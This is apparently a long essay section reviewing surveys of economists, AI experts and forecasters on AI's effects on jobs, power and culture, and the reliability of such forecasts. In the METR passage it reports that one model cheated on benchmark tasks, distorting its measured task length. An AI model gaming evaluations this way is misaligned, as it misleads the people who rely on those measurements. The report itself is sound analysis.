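Karger and colleagues ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and studies predictions. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and said how likely each was to be the closest match:

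- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student, and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and write high-quality novels. Robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract, and robots can help in any home or factory.

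Karger and colleagues counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people were at the time of the survey. They also told respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of these abilities, so a respondent could predict rapid progress but slow economic change.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups largely agreed. Economists put the chance of at least moderate progress at 61%, AI experts at 62%, the public at 59% and superforecasters at 55%.

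The median economist, taking everything into account, expected economic growth of 2.5% a year and a labor force participation rate of 58% in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected 3.5% growth and 55% participation, with the richest tenth of Americans holding 80% of the country's wealth. The extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be.

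The paper's abstract gives a growth rate of around 4% in the rapid scenario, which Karger and colleagues attribute to "experts", a group that apparently includes people in AI companies and policy as well as economists. The 3.5% figure is for economists alone.

Some of these figures have precedents. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001, and its richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. Labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs, but it has never been as low as 55% in the official series, which starts in 1948.

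Economists attributed about half of the fall in participation to AI, which gives the figure of 10 million. They presumably attributed much of the rest to ageing. But the Congressional Budget Office, which also accounts for ageing, projects participation of about 62.2% in 2050. The rapid scenario is 7.2 points lower, or about 20 million people if each point represents 2.76 million, as it would in 2030. The estimate of 10 million therefore depends on the economists' gloomier view of participation without AI.

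They expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most people without jobs would have stopped looking for work. By contrast, Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

The economists mostly explained why they expected so little change with familiar arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption, such as the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some also expected trade wars or an ageing population to offset part of the gain. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs. A few of them doubted that the United States would still exist in such a world, or that its GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

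These forecasts are much lower than the growth rates in some economic models. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, while the economists' 80% range for growth in 2050, assuming rapid progress, was 1% to 7%. The forecasts are compatible with the model, which assumes full automation, because AI that surpasses people at most tasks may still leave some that only people can do. But the range does show that the economists consider explosive growth unlikely even with extremely capable AI. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

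Economists were also pessimistic about the government's response. About 72% of them supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. Even if the government adopted it, they expected it to raise labor force participation by just one percentage point by 2030 in the rapid scenario, a little over a quarter of the fall they predicted by then.

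The public favoured broader measures, with 57% supporting a job guarantee and 48% a universal basic income, compared with 14% and 37% of economists. Economists expected a basic income to reduce labour force participation by two percentage points. That is a drawback if the aim is to keep people in work, but some of those who left might be glad to give up jobs they had kept only for the money.

### How likely is a much larger fall?

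The median forecasts describe a disruption that a rich country could probably manage. We can estimate the chance of something worse from the economists' 80% credible interval. They thought that if AI progressed rapidly, participation in 2050 had an 80% chance of being between 45.5% and 61%.

If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 10% chance that participation will be below 45.5%. The rapid scenario itself has a 14% chance, so the chance of both is

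0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014, or 1.4%

Participation of 45.5% would be about 17 points lower than in 2025, or roughly 47 million fewer people in the labour force. That would be more than four times the economists' central estimate of AI's effect.

The calculation is crude, partly because it multiplies two group figures, which ignores how each economist's two forecasts are related. Suppose half the economists give rapid progress a 4% chance and the other half give it 24%. Suppose also that one half sees a 5% chance of a very large fall in participation after rapid progress, and the other half sees a 15% chance. Multiplying the group averages, 14% and 10%, gives a 1.4% chance of both. But the average of the economists' individual chances of both is 1.9% if the half that thinks rapid progress more likely gives the 15% figure, and 0.9% if that half gives the 5% figure.

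The calculation also leaves out every other route to the same result. AI that reached the rapid scenario's abilities in 2035 instead of 2030 would still have fifteen years to affect the labour force by 2050. If the moderate scenario, which has a 47% chance, carried a 2% risk of such a fall, the total would rise from 1.4% to about 2.3%. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how well people judge their own uncertainty.

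More importantly, low participation isn't necessarily a catastrophe. If 45% of adults work, the others might have retired comfortably at fifty on their share of AI profits, or they might be unable to find work and receive very little from the state. Relative disempowerment is also possible with high participation, if people keep their jobs but lose most of their influence. So 1.4% is best read as a rough estimate of the chance of one route to an enormous withdrawal from work, not as the economists' probability of disaster.

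### More like electricity or agriculture?

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters about AI's development and effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One question was about where AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. The table shows the average probability for each level. The figures in the first row are 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

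| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | At most a technology of the decade, such as credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | A technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | A technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | A technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half of the gap between the two groups in nine months. The level that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

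In the second round, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. That round took place before AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics later in 2026.

The scale measures how important a technology is, not whether it is good for people. Agriculture made cities and writing possible, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were less healthy than the foragers before them. AI could reach level 9 by making everyone rich or by leaving most people powerless.

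Still, the answers set a loose upper limit on the probability of the worst outcomes. Absolute disempowerment would surely put AI at level 9 or 10, so if the experts are consistent, they give it on average at most a 35% chance of happening by 2040. Their actual estimate is presumably much lower, because that 35% also includes every very good outcome.

The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. Here, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

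Multiplying these figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047. For office work, AGI would nearly meet the first condition for a lasting catastrophe, which is that AI can replace people in most roles. The definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and AGI would not meet the other conditions.

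### Decisions, problem-solving and relationships

In the same round, the panel's participants said whether AI would make Americans better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. Their answers are the closest thing to a forecast of AI's everyday effects on how people think and live together.

| Share who expect that | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
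| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Experts were more likely than the public to expect people to get better at making difficult decisions (58.3% versus 36.9%). Slightly more of the public, 39%, expected people to get worse. The panel also answered a question about creative thinking, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no figures for it.

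The answers about relationships are the most worrying. Most experts seem to expect at least some of the loss that *Memetic Capture* describes, in which AI companions replace other people. If the same experts answered both questions, at least a quarter of them expect AI to damage people's relationships but still expect it to be good for the country overall.

However, these figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Someone who is 55% sure that relationships will suffer counts the same as someone who is 99% sure. Neither has to say how large the damage will be, so either a small drop in the number of close friends people have or an epidemic of loneliness would prove them right.

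The answers about problem-solving are also hard to interpret. A person with an AI assistant may solve far more problems than before but become worse at solving them alone. The first effect is probably more important to an employer, and the second to a society that might one day want to manage without AI. Similarly, people might make better decisions because AI helps them think or because they do whatever it recommends, but they would keep much of their influence only in the first case.

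### Experts on catastrophe by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey that comes closest to asking about catastrophic disruption. It was a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. They rated 24 kinds of risk, but each expert estimated severity only for the risks within their expertise.

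In its study, the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carried on as they were, and one in which they took practical and cost-effective precautions. The table shows the four risks closest to gradual disempowerment, with definitions shortened from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

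| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | AI concentrates power and resources in a few groups | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | AI automates jobs, makes them worse or widens inequality | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | People hand key decisions to AI and lose control of their lives | 5% to 10% |
| Devaluation of human effort | AI disrupts creative industries, makes culture more uniform and reduces appreciation for human skill | 5% to 10% |

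The ranges in the last two rows follow from two of the study's results. Experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions, but gave only five of them more than a 10% chance. Without precautions, they gave power centralisation an 18% chance.

These probabilities are very high for a five-year period, but they are closer to the economists' forecasts than they look. In the rapid scenario, economists expected labour force participation to fall by 3.5 points by 2030. If AI caused half of that fall, it would put nearly 5 million Americans out of the labour force. At $60,000 each, they would lose almost $300 billion a year in pay, enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment is not much more pessimistic.

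The 11% is therefore not the probability of absolute disempowerment, or even of a depression. Adding up the 24 risks would also be a mistake, because many of the catastrophes would happen together. For example, an AI company that took over most of an economy would concentrate power and destroy jobs at the same time.

Devaluation of human effort is the risk in these surveys that comes closest to damage to human-centred culture and output. Only 51 experts listed it as a subject they knew about, fewer than for any other risk except environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, while 127 listed loss of human agency. The category also combines several outcomes that could occur separately. For instance, culture could become more uniform while creative industries prospered, or musicians could lose their income while music became more varied.

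Some experts wrote comments about slow, cumulative harm. One estimated a 10% chance that loss of human agency would cause a catastrophe, or 5% with precautions, arguing that cheap safeguards rarely address gradual disempowerment. Another worried that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and then be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Five years is a short time for either process, so the same experts might give considerably higher figures for 2050.

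The experts also rated how vulnerable different sectors were. They put arts, entertainment and recreation, a category covering live performance, sport, museums, theme parks and casinos, among the less vulnerable. Publishing, film, broadcasting and recorded music belonged to the information sector, which they considered one of the most vulnerable. They stressed the risks of disinformation and loss of privacy there, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether they expected writers and musicians to lose their audiences.

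When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth for severity. Perhaps experts expect overreliance to be very common but rarely disastrous within five years.

Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the prediction site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Such loose agreement is not very reassuring, because estimates of 11% and 1.1% would count as agreeing.

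### Who will have power in 2035?

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI and the distribution of power in 2035. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state groups to gain leverage over governments, and almost 70% thought the leading AI companies would be the most powerful of these groups. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

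These experts mostly predict that power will move from governments to companies. That would leave some people in control, but it could disempower everyone else, because people can vote out a government but most have no say in who runs an AI company. One of the experts' main concerns was regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. About 68% also thought the productivity benefits would go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors.

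The forecasters were almost evenly split on how many groups would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens of states and other organisations. If dozens could build it, power would be less concentrated, but AI's owners would find it harder to agree to slow down.

More than 70% said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for better governance. If the harm is a gradual loss of influence, there may be no such accident to prompt a response.

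### What AI researchers have said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest earlier forecast of this kind. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A survey the year before put that date at 2060.

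The researchers also forecast that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116. That is nearly seventy years later than their previous forecast, although the two questions sound almost the same. Both forecasts were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would actually replace the workers.

Some of the shorter-term forecasts were about culture. Researchers thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI could write a new song that people couldn't distinguish from one by a star such as Taylor Swift, but they did not predict how many people would want to listen to it.

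About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of all respondents thought that AI's potential to worsen inequality and its potential to strengthen authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Grace and colleagues asked directly about disempowerment in one question, but combined it with extinction by asking for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think it is that people will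 survive but lose control.

Later surveys have asked researchers about their worries and preferences instead. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats are not their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because people may worry most about a harm they consider nearly certain, even if they see a 10% chance of something far worse.

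In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This shows considerable unease, but it isn't a forecast. Someone might want to slow down because they think disaster is likely, or because they think even a 2% chance is too high.

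### The missing forecasts about culture

None of these surveys asked what share of the music, books or films people enjoy will be mainly human-made. They also didn't ask how many people will still write, paint or play an instrument, or whether the best human work will improve more slowly. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario includes AI that can write prizewinning books, but they asked only about its economic consequences, such as growth and wealth. The Delphi study asked about a more uniform culture only as part of a much broader category.

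Forecasters could already answer more specific questions. A survey could ask what share of Deezer's streams fully AI-generated tracks will get in 2030, and what share they would get if Deezer recommended them. It could also ask how many tracks that aren't fully AI-generated the service will receive each day, since a fall by half would be a strong sign that people were releasing less music. Other subjects would need new data first. For example, a forecast about whether novels will become more alike can't be scored until people agree on how to measure similarity.

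Forecasts of political influence have a similar gap. The experts surveyed by CFR predicted which organisations would gain power, but not whether large majorities of citizens would still get the policies they asked for. Researchers could choose a set of policies that at least 70% of voters support and ask forecasters how many will be law ten years later.

The most important missing forecast is about recovery. The economists predicted how far participation might fall by 2050, but not whether it would rise afterwards. Even a perfect forecast for 2050 wouldn't show whether the loss was permanent. A survey could ask them to suppose that participation had fallen below 50% by 2040, and then to estimate the chance that people's incomes and political influence would be back to their earlier levels by 2060.

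## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but many predictions of sudden disruption to jobs have come too early. Forecasters' answers also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. In one survey, a change of wording alone moved the expected arrival of human-level AI by 17 years.

### How past forecasts turned out

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

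| AI's result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all four of these forecasts wrong, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Both groups still made that mistake, and the superforecasters' error was worse.

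The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual amount. Forecasters may be more prone to overestimate progress when it depends on building expensive equipment, as it does for robots and power stations for AI.

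Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the median of everybody's forecasts didn't clearly beat that rule either. But the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to pay more attention to a survey's median than to any one famous expert.

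### A forecast that aged in weeks

METR measures AI by how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks it can complete. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

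The panel seems to have extended an old trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, task length would reach 3.5 hours by the end of December at the slower rate and 5.6 hours at the faster one. Those rates are for tasks that AI completes half the time, but METR finds very similar trends at an 80% success rate.

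The measure has since become much harder to interpret. When METR added Mythos, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's task length was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

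In November, METR added much longer tasks to its tests. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that in METR's original data, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every four months. If the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time has grown at that rate since May, it will reach about 12 hours by the end of 2026, more than three times what the experts predicted.

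Even people who follow this measure for a living have set their forecasts too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. Seven weeks later, a new model had raised the task length from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, though, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours.

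Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, included a curve in which AI could complete four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that summer. In May 2026 the record at 80% reliability was 3 hours and 6 minutes, still below the curve's level five months earlier. Greenblatt had also thought it plausible that AI would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes at that success rate.

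### Does faster AI mean more disruption?

Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its social effects by as much. In the earlier bottleneck example, AI does 90% of tasks and people do the rest. If AI does its tasks a hundred times as fast as people did, when a forecaster expected ten times, output rises 9.2-fold instead of 5.3-fold. A tenfold error about AI's speed therefore leads to a less than twofold error about output. But if AI does 99% of tasks at the higher speed, output rises about fifty-fold. Underestimating how many kinds of work AI can do is therefore a much more serious mistake than underestimating how well it does the work it can already do.

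METR's tests mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about how many kinds of work AI can do. METR also points out that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic checks. It measures the tasks by how long they take people who are more like new contractors than employees who know the project.

The gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work appears to be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on AI's performance in real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those measured at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The ratio could be smaller for ordinary office work, since research is unusually messy, or larger for jobs that depend on persuading people. Someone who had predicted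 the benchmark perfectly could still have badly overestimated AI's usefulness at work.

Predictions about whole occupations have often come too early. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is the best-known example. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do, not what employers would choose, but many people read it as a forecast of mass unemployment. The country has since added about 20 million jobs, though the two decades aren't over.

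AI researchers have come to expect faster progress overall, but they think machines will take longer to master some jobs. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later than researchers had predicted in 2016. AI researcher was the only one of the four occupations whose predicted date moved earlier.

A few effects have arrived sooner than expected. US firms adopted AI slightly faster than they had predicted, and the STOC conference received more papers than the top of the range its committee had predicted. Both involved software that people could start using immediately. This suggests a rough rule for the forecasts in the previous section: effects are most likely to arrive early in writing, music and code, and less likely to do so where AI needs machinery, a licence or a customer's trust.

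### What economists really disagree about

Two economists might make different forecasts for 2050 because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. A variance decomposition estimates how much each kind of disagreement contributes. Suppose four economists all expect labour force participation of 60% unless AI progresses rapidly:

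| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Participation after rapid progress | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 58% | 59.6% |
| B | 40% | 58% | 59.2% |
| C | 20% | 46% | 57.2% |
| D | 40% | 46% | 54.4% |

Each overall forecast is a weighted average. For D, it is 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 60 = 54.4. The forecasts have a mean of 57.6 and a variance of 4.24. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how spread out the forecasts are.

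If all four economists gave rapid progress the same 30% chance but kept their own views about its effects, the variance would fall only to 3.24, so views about effects account for about 76% of the disagreement. If they instead agreed that participation would be 52% after rapid progress but kept their own views about its probability, the variance would fall to 0.64, or 15% of the total. The rest comes from the way the two beliefs combine, because the probability of rapid progress changes a forecast more when the economist expects that progress to do more damage.

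Karger and colleagues use three scenarios to apply this idea to real forecasts. They conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about the effects of highly capable AI. This contradicts a common view that economists expect little change because they don't believe AI will get very good. It also suggests that another year of impressive test results won't resolve this disagreement. Evidence on whether firms replace people with AI, and what happens to those people, would be more useful.

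However, the survey doesn't fully separate disagreements about the pace of AI progress from disagreements about its effects. Everyone read the same description of AI in 2030, but their forecasts were for 2050. One economist might imagine that AI stays at the rapid scenario's level for twenty years, while another imagines that it can do every remaining job by 2035. Their disagreement about AI progress after 2030 would look like a disagreement about economics in the survey results. Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may therefore be about whether any bottleneck tasks will be left.

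A decomposition also explains only why forecasts differ, not whether they are right. If all four economists in the example had said 59%, the variance would be zero, but they could all still be wrong. Participants in the 2022 tournament made much the same mistake about AI as one another.

### When is a loss catastrophic?

The percentages in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues depend on an unusually broad definition of catastrophe that includes losses of $100 billion alongside a million deaths or the collapse of democracy. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of annual US output, and less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005.

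These thresholds are far from equal. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that rate, a million deaths would equal about $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold.

The chance of meeting at least one threshold can't be lower than the chance of meeting the most likely one. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to losses above $100 billion, 1% to a million deaths and 0.5% to the collapse of democracy. This expert should report a chance of catastrophe between 10% and 11.5%, nearly all of it from financial losses. A second expert with the same beliefs who thought only about deaths would report 1%. The average of their answers would be about 6%, which is neither the chance they give to the financial losses nor the chance they give to a million deaths.

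Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that irreversible authoritarian rule might belong in the same severity category as 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes to the thresholds could push a risk above or below 10%. They needed a common scale to compare 24 very different risks, and no better one was available.

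The thresholds may also have affected the ranking of risks. Unemployment and environmental damage, which are easy to express in dollars, were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. It is much harder to put a price on people giving up music or no longer understanding their own laws. The study's lower figures for loss of human agency and devaluation of human effort could partly reflect that difficulty, so they are poor evidence that cultural harm is unlikely.

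### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues deliberately asked the same questions in different ways. They asked some researchers how many years away a 50% chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was, and the combined answer was 17 years. They asked others how likely such machines were within a set number of years, and those answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

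Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The researchers' much later date for automating every occupation could be another effect of wording, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about occupations only after a series of questions on particular jobs, such as surgery, and thinking about those jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

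Estimates of very unlikely events can be even less stable. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how researchers asked. They gave much lower numbers if they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but most had not thought extensively about AI's social impact.

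Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions seemed to take existential risk for granted. Respondents had to assume in some questions that human-level AI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others suspected bias because AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders who worry about existential risk.

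Katja Grace replied that it was worth finding out in at least one survey whether most AI researchers shared this concern, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. Her team had also tried to prevent bias by paying participants, saying little about the survey's content in the invitation and checking whether particular groups were more likely to respond. They found no sign of bias large enough to change the results much, although only 15% of those invited took part.

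Dietterich's objection applies less to the questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. At least one of these didn't tell people to assume human-level AI, and the answers were similar to those that did rest on that assumption. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because someone can type "5%" without imagining any particular sequence of events, and the survey didn't require anyone to explain the number.

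University College London's survey asked researchers about their worries with an open question, which avoids suggesting an answer. According to figures from RAI UK, only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, 7.1% mentioned jobs, and 1% each mentioned human disempowerment and the loss of human creativity. By contrast, 47% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey said that automation leaving most people economically powerless warranted substantial or extreme concern.

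Open questions are better for finding out what people already have in mind, while closed questions are better for finding out what they think of a possibility they may never have considered. Gradual disempowerment is an unfamiliar idea, so the 1% probably reflects how few people had it in mind more than how many would reject it. Neither figure measures how likely gradual disempowerment is.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

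These surveys mostly reached people who study or build AI, analyse its economics, or make forecasts as a hobby or a job. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading AI conferences and journals. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that their survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and that junior researchers might be more likely to respond because they have fewer emails to answer. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia also expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America.

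None of the expert surveys specifically recruited artists, historians or anthropologists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. It recommends bringing in historians of technology and cognitive scientists, among others.

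Artists and scholars of culture could improve the questions in these surveys. A working composer would know to ask about commissions for adverts and games, not just streaming. An anthropologist might ask whether teenagers still learn songs from one another, and a historian might ask how many apprentices a craft needs to survive. Their absence may help explain why the surveys include so few questions about culture. Artists would not necessarily make more accurate predictions, though. Subject experts did no better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and illustrators who have lost clients may be too gloomy, just as people at AI companies may be too enthusiastic.

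### Forecasting something that has never happened

Extending trends works well in ordinary times, which is partly why the simple rules did so well in the 2022 tournament. Many of its questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts that a rare disaster won't happen this year will score well in every year without one.

If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who predicts every year that it won't happen will be right in 98% of years, but there is about a 40% chance that it will happen at some point in 25 years. Waiting a few years would barely help us distinguish a serious risk from one ten times smaller, because five years without the disaster are 90% likely if the annual risk is 2% and 99% likely if it is 0.2%.

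In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Their track records so far provide very little reason to prefer either number, because the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were.

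Trends also need a reliable scale. METR's chart treats every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times and found that plausible errors could more than double or halve the task lengths, but changed the doubling rate by less than 10%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale guarantees that one more unit always means the same improvement in AI, so a curve that bends upwards on one test might look straight on another.

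Even a reliable trend in AI's abilities wouldn't show when society might change in some new way. Forecasts for 2050 rely largely on evidence from decades when people did most of the thinking, and in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise before they collapse. Theoretical models can describe such a change, but their results vary widely. Grace and colleagues list five attempts to calculate when human-level or transformative AI will arrive, with median dates ranging from 2052 to after the year 3000.

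Even the order in which AI reaches milestones can be hard to predict, so forecasts of which parts of culture it will disrupt first should be treated with caution. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI solved several such problems in 2026.

### Why bother with forecasts?

An explicit forecast can be scored against what happened, unlike a warning that AI "may transform everything" or a reassurance that people always adapt. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened, so lower scores are better. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

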